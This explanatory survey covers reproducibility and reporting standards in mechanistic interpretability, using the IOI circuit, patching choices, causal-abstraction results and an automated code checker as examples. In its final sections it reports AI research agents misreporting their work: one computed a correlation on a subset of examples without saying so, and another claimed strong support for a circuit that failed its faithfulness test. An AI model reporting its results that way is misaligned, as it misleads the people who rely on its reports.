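# Reproducibility and reporting standards in interpretability research

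## How an interpretability study is done and reported

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's output, and nobody records what those numbers do. Researchers have to work it out afterwards by measuring and intervening, and then publish what they found. A result is reproducible if an outsider can get it again, and reporting standards set out what a publication must contain for an outsider to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

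*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual study in three steps: researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Some studies instead start with a human concept and look for the corresponding part of the network. Either way, the researcher makes many small decisions, which are easiest to see by following one study through.

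### The task and the measure

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how a small language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It suits interpretability research because it can be solved in three short steps, and researchers can look for parts of the network that carry out each one: to find the names in the sentence, to discard any name that occurs twice, and to output the one that remains.

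Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. To make the prompts, the researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 places and objects.

They also needed a numerical measure of how well the network does. To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is zero when the two names are equally probable and positive when "Mary" is more probable. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable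 as "John".

The same network can look better or worse depending on the metric. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name on 99.3% of the prompts, but gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, because other words take a large share. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model solves 79.7% of the IOI prompts it was given. This figure is lower than 99.3% probably because the later study counts a success only when the correct name scores above every other token, though the prompts may also differ. Readers cannot tell which of these figures to expect from a paper that reports only "accuracy on IOI".

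### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers next create corrupted prompts, which resemble the originals but lack the information under study. Wang and colleagues kept their templates and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no right answer.

With both sets in hand a researcher can do activation patching. She runs the network on the original prompt and stores one component's activation, meaning the numbers that the component produces. Then she runs the network on the corrupted prompt, overwrites that component's activation with the stored one, and lets the rest of the network compute onward. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the result as the score after patching minus the score before:

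$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, $k$ is the component and $F$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. A large value suggests that component $k$ carries information the answer depends on.

Researchers can also patch from an altered prompt into an ordinary one, in which case a large drop in the logit difference marks an important component. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took the output of four heads from prompts in which Mary and the first John had swapped places, and inserted it into runs on the ordinary prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, a patching score of −4.54, and John became the more probable name.

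Their main search tool, path patching, is narrower. It changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values, so no effect can travel through a third head. They started at the output and worked backwards, finding first the heads that copy a name to the output, then the heads that make those copying heads attend less to the repeated name, and finally the heads that detect the repetition.

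Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. They averaged over the corrupted prompts because every ordinary IOI prompt contains a repeated name, and an average over ordinary prompts would preserve the signal they wanted to delete.

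A circuit is the set of components that a researcher holds responsible for a behaviour, together with the connections between them. The IOI circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it, 87% of the full network's logit difference remained. The field calls this percentage the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit leaves out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the network's other main kind of layer. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first left the network unable to do the task. They left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

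Ablating the three main copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues included eight of these backup heads among the circuit's 26, choosing those with an effect above 2%. They write that this threshold was arbitrary, but that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

Researchers have no rule for when to stop checking their results. Wang and colleagues list checks on two classes of heads that they omitted for lack of time. They also searched for weak spots by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network to see whether the two still behaved alike. In the worst case, the two differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Because they reported this result, readers can see that the circuit is incomplete.

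### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Other studies use other tools, and each tool requires its own decisions. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They choose the layer, the type of classifier and the training examples. One could train a probe on IOI prompts to tell whether a name has already occurred. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it, so Lan and colleagues advise following a probe with an intervention.

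Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because they often respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it usually gets a verbal label after someone has looked at texts on which it is active. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, the number of features allowed to be active at once, the seed that sets the random starting point of training, and the texts that appear in the figure. A label can also be too broad, and Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may not activate on some instances of the concept it supposedly represents.

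Steering changes a model's activations during a run to shift the output in a particular way, for instance by adding a feature's direction to them. The researcher decides where to intervene, how strongly, and which prompts to use to judge the effect. Lan and colleagues caution that steering may work less well on inputs that differ from those used to develop it.

### Where an outsider finds the choices

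Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, describes a circuit analysis as eight choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompts, the seed and the granularity. Combining published options for seven of them gave 18,480 possible analyses of one task in one network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six decisions within ablation alone, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections and whether to do so at every position in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six.

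The IOI paper is a fairly open one, and an outsider can still locate only part of this in its text.

| Choice | In the IOI study | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Main text |
| Prompts | 15 templates with random names, places and objects | Templates in an appendix, word lists absent |
| Corrupted prompts | Same templates, three unrelated names | Main text |
| Kind of ablation | Average activation, separately for each template | Main text, but without the number of prompts averaged |
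| Metric | Logit difference | Main text |
| Threshold | 2% effect for backup heads | Appendix |
| Seed | Unknown | Absent |
| Examples shown | Attention patterns of four backup heads on a sample sentence | Appendix, with no word on how the authors picked the sentence |
| Stopping point | Some checks omitted for lack of time | Main text |

Authors usually state the model, the task, the metric and the general kind of ablation. Sample sizes for intermediate steps, word lists and seeds often appear only in the code. Miller and colleagues report that the averages in the IOI study were computed from about seven examples per template, a number that Wang and colleagues do not give in the paper. The omission matters because the faithfulness score rises with the number of examples.

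Wang and colleagues released their code, so a patient reader can recover much of what the text leaves out. But released code normally contains only the analysis that the researchers kept. The prompts they tried and dropped, or a metric they abandoned, may not be recorded anywhere.

Fuller reporting is possible with modest effort. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, has an appendix that lists the models, example counts, sparsity levels, seeds and other settings for all seven of its validation studies. The paper also names two quantities that were not measured, instead of giving estimates for them.

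### Reproduction, replication, robustness and generalisation

An outsider with enough information can check a study in several ways. Reproduction means getting the reported result again with the authors' code, data and model. Replication means testing the same claim with a new implementation, new data or another model. A robustness check means repeating the analysis with other defensible settings, such as a different kind of ablation, to see whether the conclusion holds. Testing generalisation means checking whether the claim holds in cases the study did not cover, such as longer sentences or larger networks.

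Whether a test counts as replication or generalisation depends on the original claim. A test on a larger network checks generalisation if the claim was that GPT-2 small uses a certain circuit, but it is a replication if the claim was about language models in general. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. This difference is not evidence against their account of GPT-2 small. Usage also varies. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) count an independent replication run as part of "reproducibility" and put tests on new models or new data under "generalizability".

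A result can pass one of these checks and fail the next. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) generated 200 prompts using the original procedure. They found that the IOI circuit's logit difference was 89.5% of the full network's, close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported. This is nearly a reproduction, since they used the same network, circuit and templates with newly drawn names.

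Then they inserted "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the giving of the drink. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has none left to output. The full network still favoured Mary, but less strongly, with a logit difference of 2.118. The circuit alone scored 2.722, or 1.285 times as much. With a third mention of Mary, the ratio reached 2.586. The ideal ratio is 1, so a circuit that scores higher than the full network is not a good stand-in for it.

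Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the test itself. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, and the original circuit includes a route to the repetition-detecting heads only from the second "John". On the new prompts, which also repeat Mary, the ablation therefore removes the signal that Mary is repeated. The circuit suppresses John and outputs Mary almost every time, while the full network processes both signals.

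They nevertheless conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because when they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they recovered all of the old heads and added only some connections. The data fit both readings, since the same heads appeared for the new sentences but the original heads and connections did not reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves. If a paper says only that its circuit "generalises", readers cannot tell which of these was tested.

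A result can lack robustness even when the prompts stay the same. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation on this circuit, its score changed substantially.

### Why the text and the work can differ

A methods section can differ from what the researchers actually did without anyone being dishonest. Circuit research begins as exploration, and an account of every dead end in order would be close to unreadable. Authors therefore arrange the material logically, which makes the exploration look planned. Wang and colleagues present their analysis as working steadily backwards from the output, and remark that they found this order easiest, which suggests that they had tried others. They did report one surprise, that the network kept working without its main copying heads. Readers cannot tell how many other options the authors tried first, and that number matters because picking the best of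 many attempts can make a weak result look strong.

Mahale dealt with this by pre-registering the study. Before the main run, Mahale posted a timestamped analysis plan in a public repository, along with draft abstracts for either outcome. A separate file lists each later deviation, its date, and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. This method suits a study that applies known tools across a fixed grid of settings, but Wang and colleagues could hardly have pre-registered the seven classes of heads they later discovered.

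Researchers also revise papers and code at different times. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* reports 28 heads in the circuit, while the preprint abstract reports 26. Neither explains the difference, which is probably due to ordinary revision. Someone replicating the study from the conference abstract would look for two heads that aren't in the preprint's circuit.

Page limits also push details out of the main text. In the preprint by Wang and colleagues, the prose in the main sections accounts for 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. An appendix describes the other three, which they call "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are harder to interpret. An outsider who rebuilt the circuit from the main prose alone would get a smaller circuit and quite possibly a different score.

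Harmless gaps like these look the same in a written report as harmful ones. Bai and colleagues compare a study's stated plan with the code that actually ran, partly to catch researchers who quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave more favourable results. One report they examined was written by an AI research agent that had computed a key correlation on only a subset of its examples. They discovered this when a rerun produced a different number.

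## Whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims

A paper can report every prompt, seed and threshold and still omit the reasoning that connects its measurements to its conclusion. For example, it might report that ablating certain heads lowered the logit difference and conclude that those heads carry out the task. This causal claim follows from the experiment only under further conditions, such as that no other heads could have done the same job. Statisticians and econometricians call such a condition an identification assumption. A causal claim is identifiable when the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer.

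Suppose that two heads, A and B, can each produce a behaviour alone.

| Heads left in place | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| A and B | Present |
| A only | Present |
| B only | Present |
| Neither | Absent |

If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who ablates them one at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither matters. Another who looks for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour may find A alone. That circuit is perfectly faithful, because the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and minimal, because ablating A as well destroys the behaviour. Someone who happens to ablate A before B finds B alone, with the same perfect scores. Papers reporting these two circuits would contradict each other, although neither would contain a measurement error.

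Researchers who name component A as the mechanism behind a behaviour assume that the network has no other route to the answer. They can test this by removing A from both the proposed circuit and the full network. If the circuit loses the behaviour but the full network keeps it, the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on the IOI circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so researchers search for ones whose removal affects the circuit and the full network differently, but they cannot rule out every such case.

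*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, uses "overdetermination" for cases where several causal pathways could each produce the same behavior. It separates these from underspecification, where many different models fit the same observations, as often happens with probes and SAEs. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as ablating those pathways together. Real networks contain redundancy, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

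Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "equivalence class" to mean a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. For example, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" belong to the same class until someone ablates A and B together. The researchers argue that ablating a discovered circuit supports a claim about the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation".

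### How many explanations fit one network

The importance of the two-head case depends on how common such redundancy is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough for a complete search. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

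They first listed every possible circuit and ran each as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) whose values matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from a candidate algorithm to the neurons that might implement it. The usual test is the interchange intervention. The researcher sets one variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on a different input, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings from algorithm to neurons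 with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if the algorithm is the same and only its location in the network differs, so these totals do not mean that the network could be running 45,000 different algorithms. But most interpretability papers also make claims about location, so the ambiguity still affects them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because for these networks the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may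 have fewer possible explanations.

All of these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. The closest they came to a realistic case was an image classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the first part of the classifier could be combined with each of these, so the whole classifier has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is some evidence that the problem persists with more complex data, though the part they could search exhaustively was as small as the earlier networks.

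Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because sparsity did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But a perfect score on these criteria is not enough to support the stronger claim that a paper has shown how the network computes its answer.

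### What causal abstraction assumes

The search that begins with an algorithm belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, under which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. A variable of the algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They intervene on those coordinates and translate the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly.

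Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can align any algorithm with any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
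5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself, then select an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the map's flexibility and need not be evidence of how the network reaches its answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on the IOI task, using an algorithm with one internal variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even on networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they cannot do the task and so violate its fifth assumption. In the model with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although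 the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. A linear map gave nearly perfect IIA only once training was complete.

Restricting the maps to linear ones also affects claims about where a variable is located in a network. In a smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. The difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps. A paper that uses a linear map to locate a variable therefore assumes linearity, and readers need to know that.

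Two results limit the conclusion. One candidate algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity, but it shows that a perfect alignment can exist without being easy to learn. The second result is more useful for reviewers. The non-linear map for the IOI task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training sentences, so testing on new names would have exposed that alignment as memorisation. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how complex a map may be and advise deciding case by case.

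### The subspace patching illusion

A linear map can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a component's activation, namely its extent along one direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top \text{act}_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

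The output can then change as though the network had read prompt $A$ even if $\mathbf{v}$ is not where the network stores the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues built a network of three hidden units in which this happens. On input $x$ the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$.

The unit $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would strongly affect the output if it changed.

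We can patch the input 5, with hidden values $(5, 0, 5)$, into the input 1, with hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, along the direction midway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two inputs differ along this direction because $h_1$ differs. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, adding $(2, 2, 0)$ to give $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the input 5, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The patch used the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, creating a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

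Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. To find where the network records which of the two names in an IOI prompt comes first, they applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues measured success by the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference. At 100%, the two names are on average equally probable, and above 100% the wrong name is more probable.

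| What was patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the correct name. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the corresponding figures were close together. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as faithful and reject the MLP direction as an illusion. The residual-stream test was slightly different because later heads can together read every direction there. For that test, Makelov and colleagues counted as readable only what the three main copying heads read.

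They tested the directions on names, places and templates absent from the DAS training data, so memorised names cannot explain the result. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS reran the IOI experiment and got about the same accuracies, so the disagreement is over what the results mean.

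Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to $h_3$, the direction in the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. Because the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, only the component $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ of $h_3$ affects the output. Patching along that component alone gives an output of 1.8, well short of 5, so $h_3$ fails the test.

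This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. In fact it removes the discrepancy:

| Direction | Full patch | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ (faithful) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
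| Between $h_1$ and $h_2$ (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Even with the corrected arithmetic, the test can't distinguish the illusory direction from the faithful one in this example, because both fail without rescaling and both pass with it. The network outputs a single number, so its output weights can read only one direction, and every patch reduces to that direction once the unreadable part is removed. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this example artificial, since rotating the hidden units would turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. The argument therefore depends on the GPT-2 results. There the MLP's output weights can read up to 768 of 3,072 dimensions, so removing the unreadable part can distinguish one direction from another.

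Wu and colleagues object separately to the GPT-2 results. Patching the MLP direction made the wrong name more likely than the correct one in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They note that the logit measure can reach about 50% without changing any predictions, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this in their paper, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components and that three components with such an effect would together reverse the prediction. Both points are sound. The measure detects partial contributions, but a reader who sees only "46.7%" could easily mistake it for the share of predictions that changed.

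Wu and colleagues' reply is most convincing on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force the model to give the answer from the other prompt, and would probably not work for any other fact.

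They also reject the word "illusion", because real activations vary in directions that later layers cannot read, and a patch that uses this variation reveals something true about the network's geometry. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute as about goals, since a DAS direction can still be good for prediction and control. That seems right for a paper that claims only control. A paper that says the network itself uses the direction must also assume that the patch did not open a dormant pathway, and the MLP figures are a good reason not to take that for granted. Atticus Geiger, the second author of the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of the paper it criticises.

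### An audit of what papers state

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) tried to measure how often papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal route, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Researchers who ablate a concept to test whether the network uses it must assume that the ablation removed all of it, since a copy elsewhere could preserve the behaviour. Researchers who use SAEs typically assume that the features are the network's own units, but this is doubtful because some features of larger SAEs are missing from smaller ones.

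One coder examined ten papers, including their main text. Two other coders then labelled thirty papers independently, using only the title, abstract, research strand, venue and year. Each paper received four codes.

| Question | Ten papers | Thirty abstracts | Kappa (thirty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it name a basis? | 8 implicit, 2 explicit without a basis | 18 to 22 implicit | 0.56 |
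| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0 in a dedicated section | 0.26 |
| Is there a test that could count against the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | – | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 19 or 26 yes | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu call it substitution when a paper uses a validation metric, such as faithfulness or IIA, to support a causal claim without stating the conditions under which the metric would establish the cause. The coders disagreed about whether seven of the thirty papers did this. The count of substitution cases is 19 under a strict rule, which gives the paper the benefit of the doubt, and 26 under a permissive one.

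Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The coders agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. The low agreement could equally come from a vague rubric, or from asking coders to judge a paper's main text by its abstract. When another coder relabelled the thirty papers, kappa against the earlier strict labels fell to 0.08 on this question.

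### How far the audit can be trusted

Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover several methods and well-known venues, and they state that the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. They released their rubric and the evidence for each paper, so others can challenge individual coding decisions.

The result they regard as most secure is that none of the thirty papers has a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But an abstract doesn't show a paper's sections, so the coders would have returned zero even if all thirty papers had one, unless the abstracts happened to mention it. The count of 19 or 26 has a similar weakness, because an abstract has room for a paper's best score but little for the conditions attached to it. The remaining finding, that none of ten papers has such a section, depends on a single coder.

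A paper can state its assumptions without giving them a separate section. Makelov and colleagues describe in ordinary prose two properties that a direction needs for a patch to work, define "disconnected" and "dormant" formally, and say which result would count against an illusion. Lin and Liu code six of the ten papers as partly discussing their assumptions. One of the six is the IOI study, which Lin and Liu fault in their introduction for not stating its assumptions.

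Some of the audit's descriptions do not match the papers it covers:

- **Size of the IOI circuit.** Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads. The circuit has 26.
- **Completeness of the IOI circuit.** They code the IOI study as containing no test that could count against its claim. Wang and colleagues did test completeness, and they reported the case in which their circuit did worst.
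- **Parallel pathways.** They complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. That paper appeared a year after the IOI study, which had already described the backup heads.
- **The model in the SAE study.** They describe *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues, as a study of GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer.
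- **The illusion paper.** They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace to be the sole driver of the effect. The paper argues that a successful patch does not justify this assumption.

The reference list also gives wrong first names for two authors, Georg Lange and Alexandre Variengien.

None of these errors changes the count of dedicated sections. But the error about completeness undermines the finding that none of the ten papers contains a test that could count against its claim, and the illusion paper, which the audit codes as offering only a partial test, has a good case for a higher mark too. The mistakes concern the ten papers whose main text the coder was supposed to have examined, so the remaining codes are hard to accept without checking. Outside coders would need to read the full texts to find out how many papers omit the assumptions themselves and not just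 the heading, and Lin and Liu say they have not done this.

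## Running the authors' code

Close reading can reveal what a paper leaves out, but checking whether the researchers did what they described requires running their code and comparing the output with the reported numbers. Bai and colleagues note that reviewers often skip this check because they lack time and the instructions are incomplete. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they presented MechEvalAgent, which uses Anthropic's Claude Code to run this check. Claude Code is an AI agent, a language model that can open files and run programs as well as write text.

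They tested it on 30 research outputs, ten of each kind:

- **AI replications.** A research agent had to rediscover a published result, such as the IOI circuit or the way a small network performs modular addition.
- **Open-ended AI studies.** A research agent worked on a question without a published answer, such as how a model detects sarcasm or recognises a misspelled word.
- **Human-written repositories.** These hold the code and documentation of research by people, including a study that locates facts inside GPT models and one that analyses a chess-playing network.

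### What the evaluator needs and checks

MechEvalAgent needs more than a paper, so each research agent had to submit a plan, the code, the data, a code walkthrough and a final report. An evaluator with all five can compare the plan with the code, the code's output with the reported numbers, and the numbers with the conclusions. The paper alone allows only the last comparison. For the human-written repositories, evaluators had to extract the goals and methods from the accompanying papers.

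The checklist has 23 items, each of which an output passes or fails.

| Group | Items | What the evaluator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree? Are the choices justified and the effects more than negligible? Do the main results come with error bars or a significance test? Did the agent carry out the study it was given? |
| Reproducibility | 11 | Does each block of code run, compute the right thing, avoid repeating another block and serve the goal? Can someone restore the software and data, rerun the study, and reach the same numbers and conclusions? |
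| Generalisability | 3 | Does the finding hold in at least one example on another model, and in one on new data? Does any new method work on a similar task? |

Bai and colleagues test reproducibility by giving a fresh session of the same model the plan and the code and having it produce the results again. They withhold the original report because the model might copy its conclusions or work backwards from them. A separate evaluator compares the two sets of results and accepts numbers within 5% of the original. They call this step replication, but it is closer to reproduction.

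MechEvalAgent evaluates every output three times, and one failed run of the three is enough to fail an item.

### What the totals contain

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure, though both totals make the problems seem worse than they are.

The reproducibility total includes untidy code. An output fails if a block of code repeats another block's computation or does not serve the project's goal, even if the results come out exactly as reported. Code quality failures were common in all three kinds of output. The human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent about repeated code only 30 to 40% of the time. When a research agent pasted the same block several times to run it on different inputs, MechEvalAgent counted this as redundant, but the judges did not.

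The three-run rule also raises the failure total. Suppose an evaluator wrongly fails an item one time in twenty. Ten of the reproducibility items apply to every output, so a faultless output would receive at least 30 verdicts across the three runs. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong failure in 30 verdicts would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. In practice, most items received the same verdict in all three runs, so the actual increase is smaller. When Bai and colleagues counted only failures in at least two of the three runs, pass rates rose, and agreement with the human judges reached 89.4%.

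The coherence total comes mostly from missing statistics. Five of the coherence items concern consistency:

| Consistency item | Outputs that failed, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Main results have a measure of uncertainty or significance | 24 |
| The code follows the plan | 7 |
| Choices and conclusions are justified | 7 |
| The effect is large enough to matter | 2 |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |

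The last count follows from the 27.3% average failure rate that Bai and colleagues report for these items. Missing error bars and significance tests are therefore enough to account for the whole 80%. The conclusions rarely contradicted the recorded results outright.

AI agents produced two thirds of the outputs, so neither total is a failure rate for published papers. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the items on average, slightly more than the AI replications (75.0%) and the open-ended AI studies (75.7%). The groups differed most clearly in statistics. All 20 AI outputs lacked a measure of uncertainty, compared with 4 of the 10 human-written repositories. All the generalisability failures were in the human-written group, partly because some of its demonstration code was tailored to one network architecture. Ten repositories are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and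 the selection was narrow because David Bau co-authored seven of the ten projects.

The human judges found 87 problems across the 30 outputs. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, missed 20, and reported 51 that the judges had not. An appendix also gives the average number of problems per project that only MechEvalAgent found, but these averages add up to about 137 for the whole set, not 51. They may include problems the judges also found, since the judges and MechEvalAgent together found 138.

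### Four gaps between report and procedure

The AI agent mentioned earlier, which was studying how a language model completes three-letter acronyms, computed its correlation on only the first 20 examples and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72, which is 9% higher and outside the 5% tolerance. The discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The human judge had not noticed anything wrong. The shortcut didn't improve the agent's result, since the full dataset gave a better one, but it would have misled readers about the sample size.

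Another agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. Its circuit had a faithfulness of −4.2%, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name. The figure in the original study was 87%. The agent still wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

A 2024 paper on erasing concepts from language models reports an analysis with probes and a test of whether the erasure withstands attacks, but in January 2026 its human-written repository had no code for either. The human judge also noticed that something was missing, but only MechEvalAgent named the two experiments. Outsiders can't check the results without the code, though the researchers may have run both experiments.

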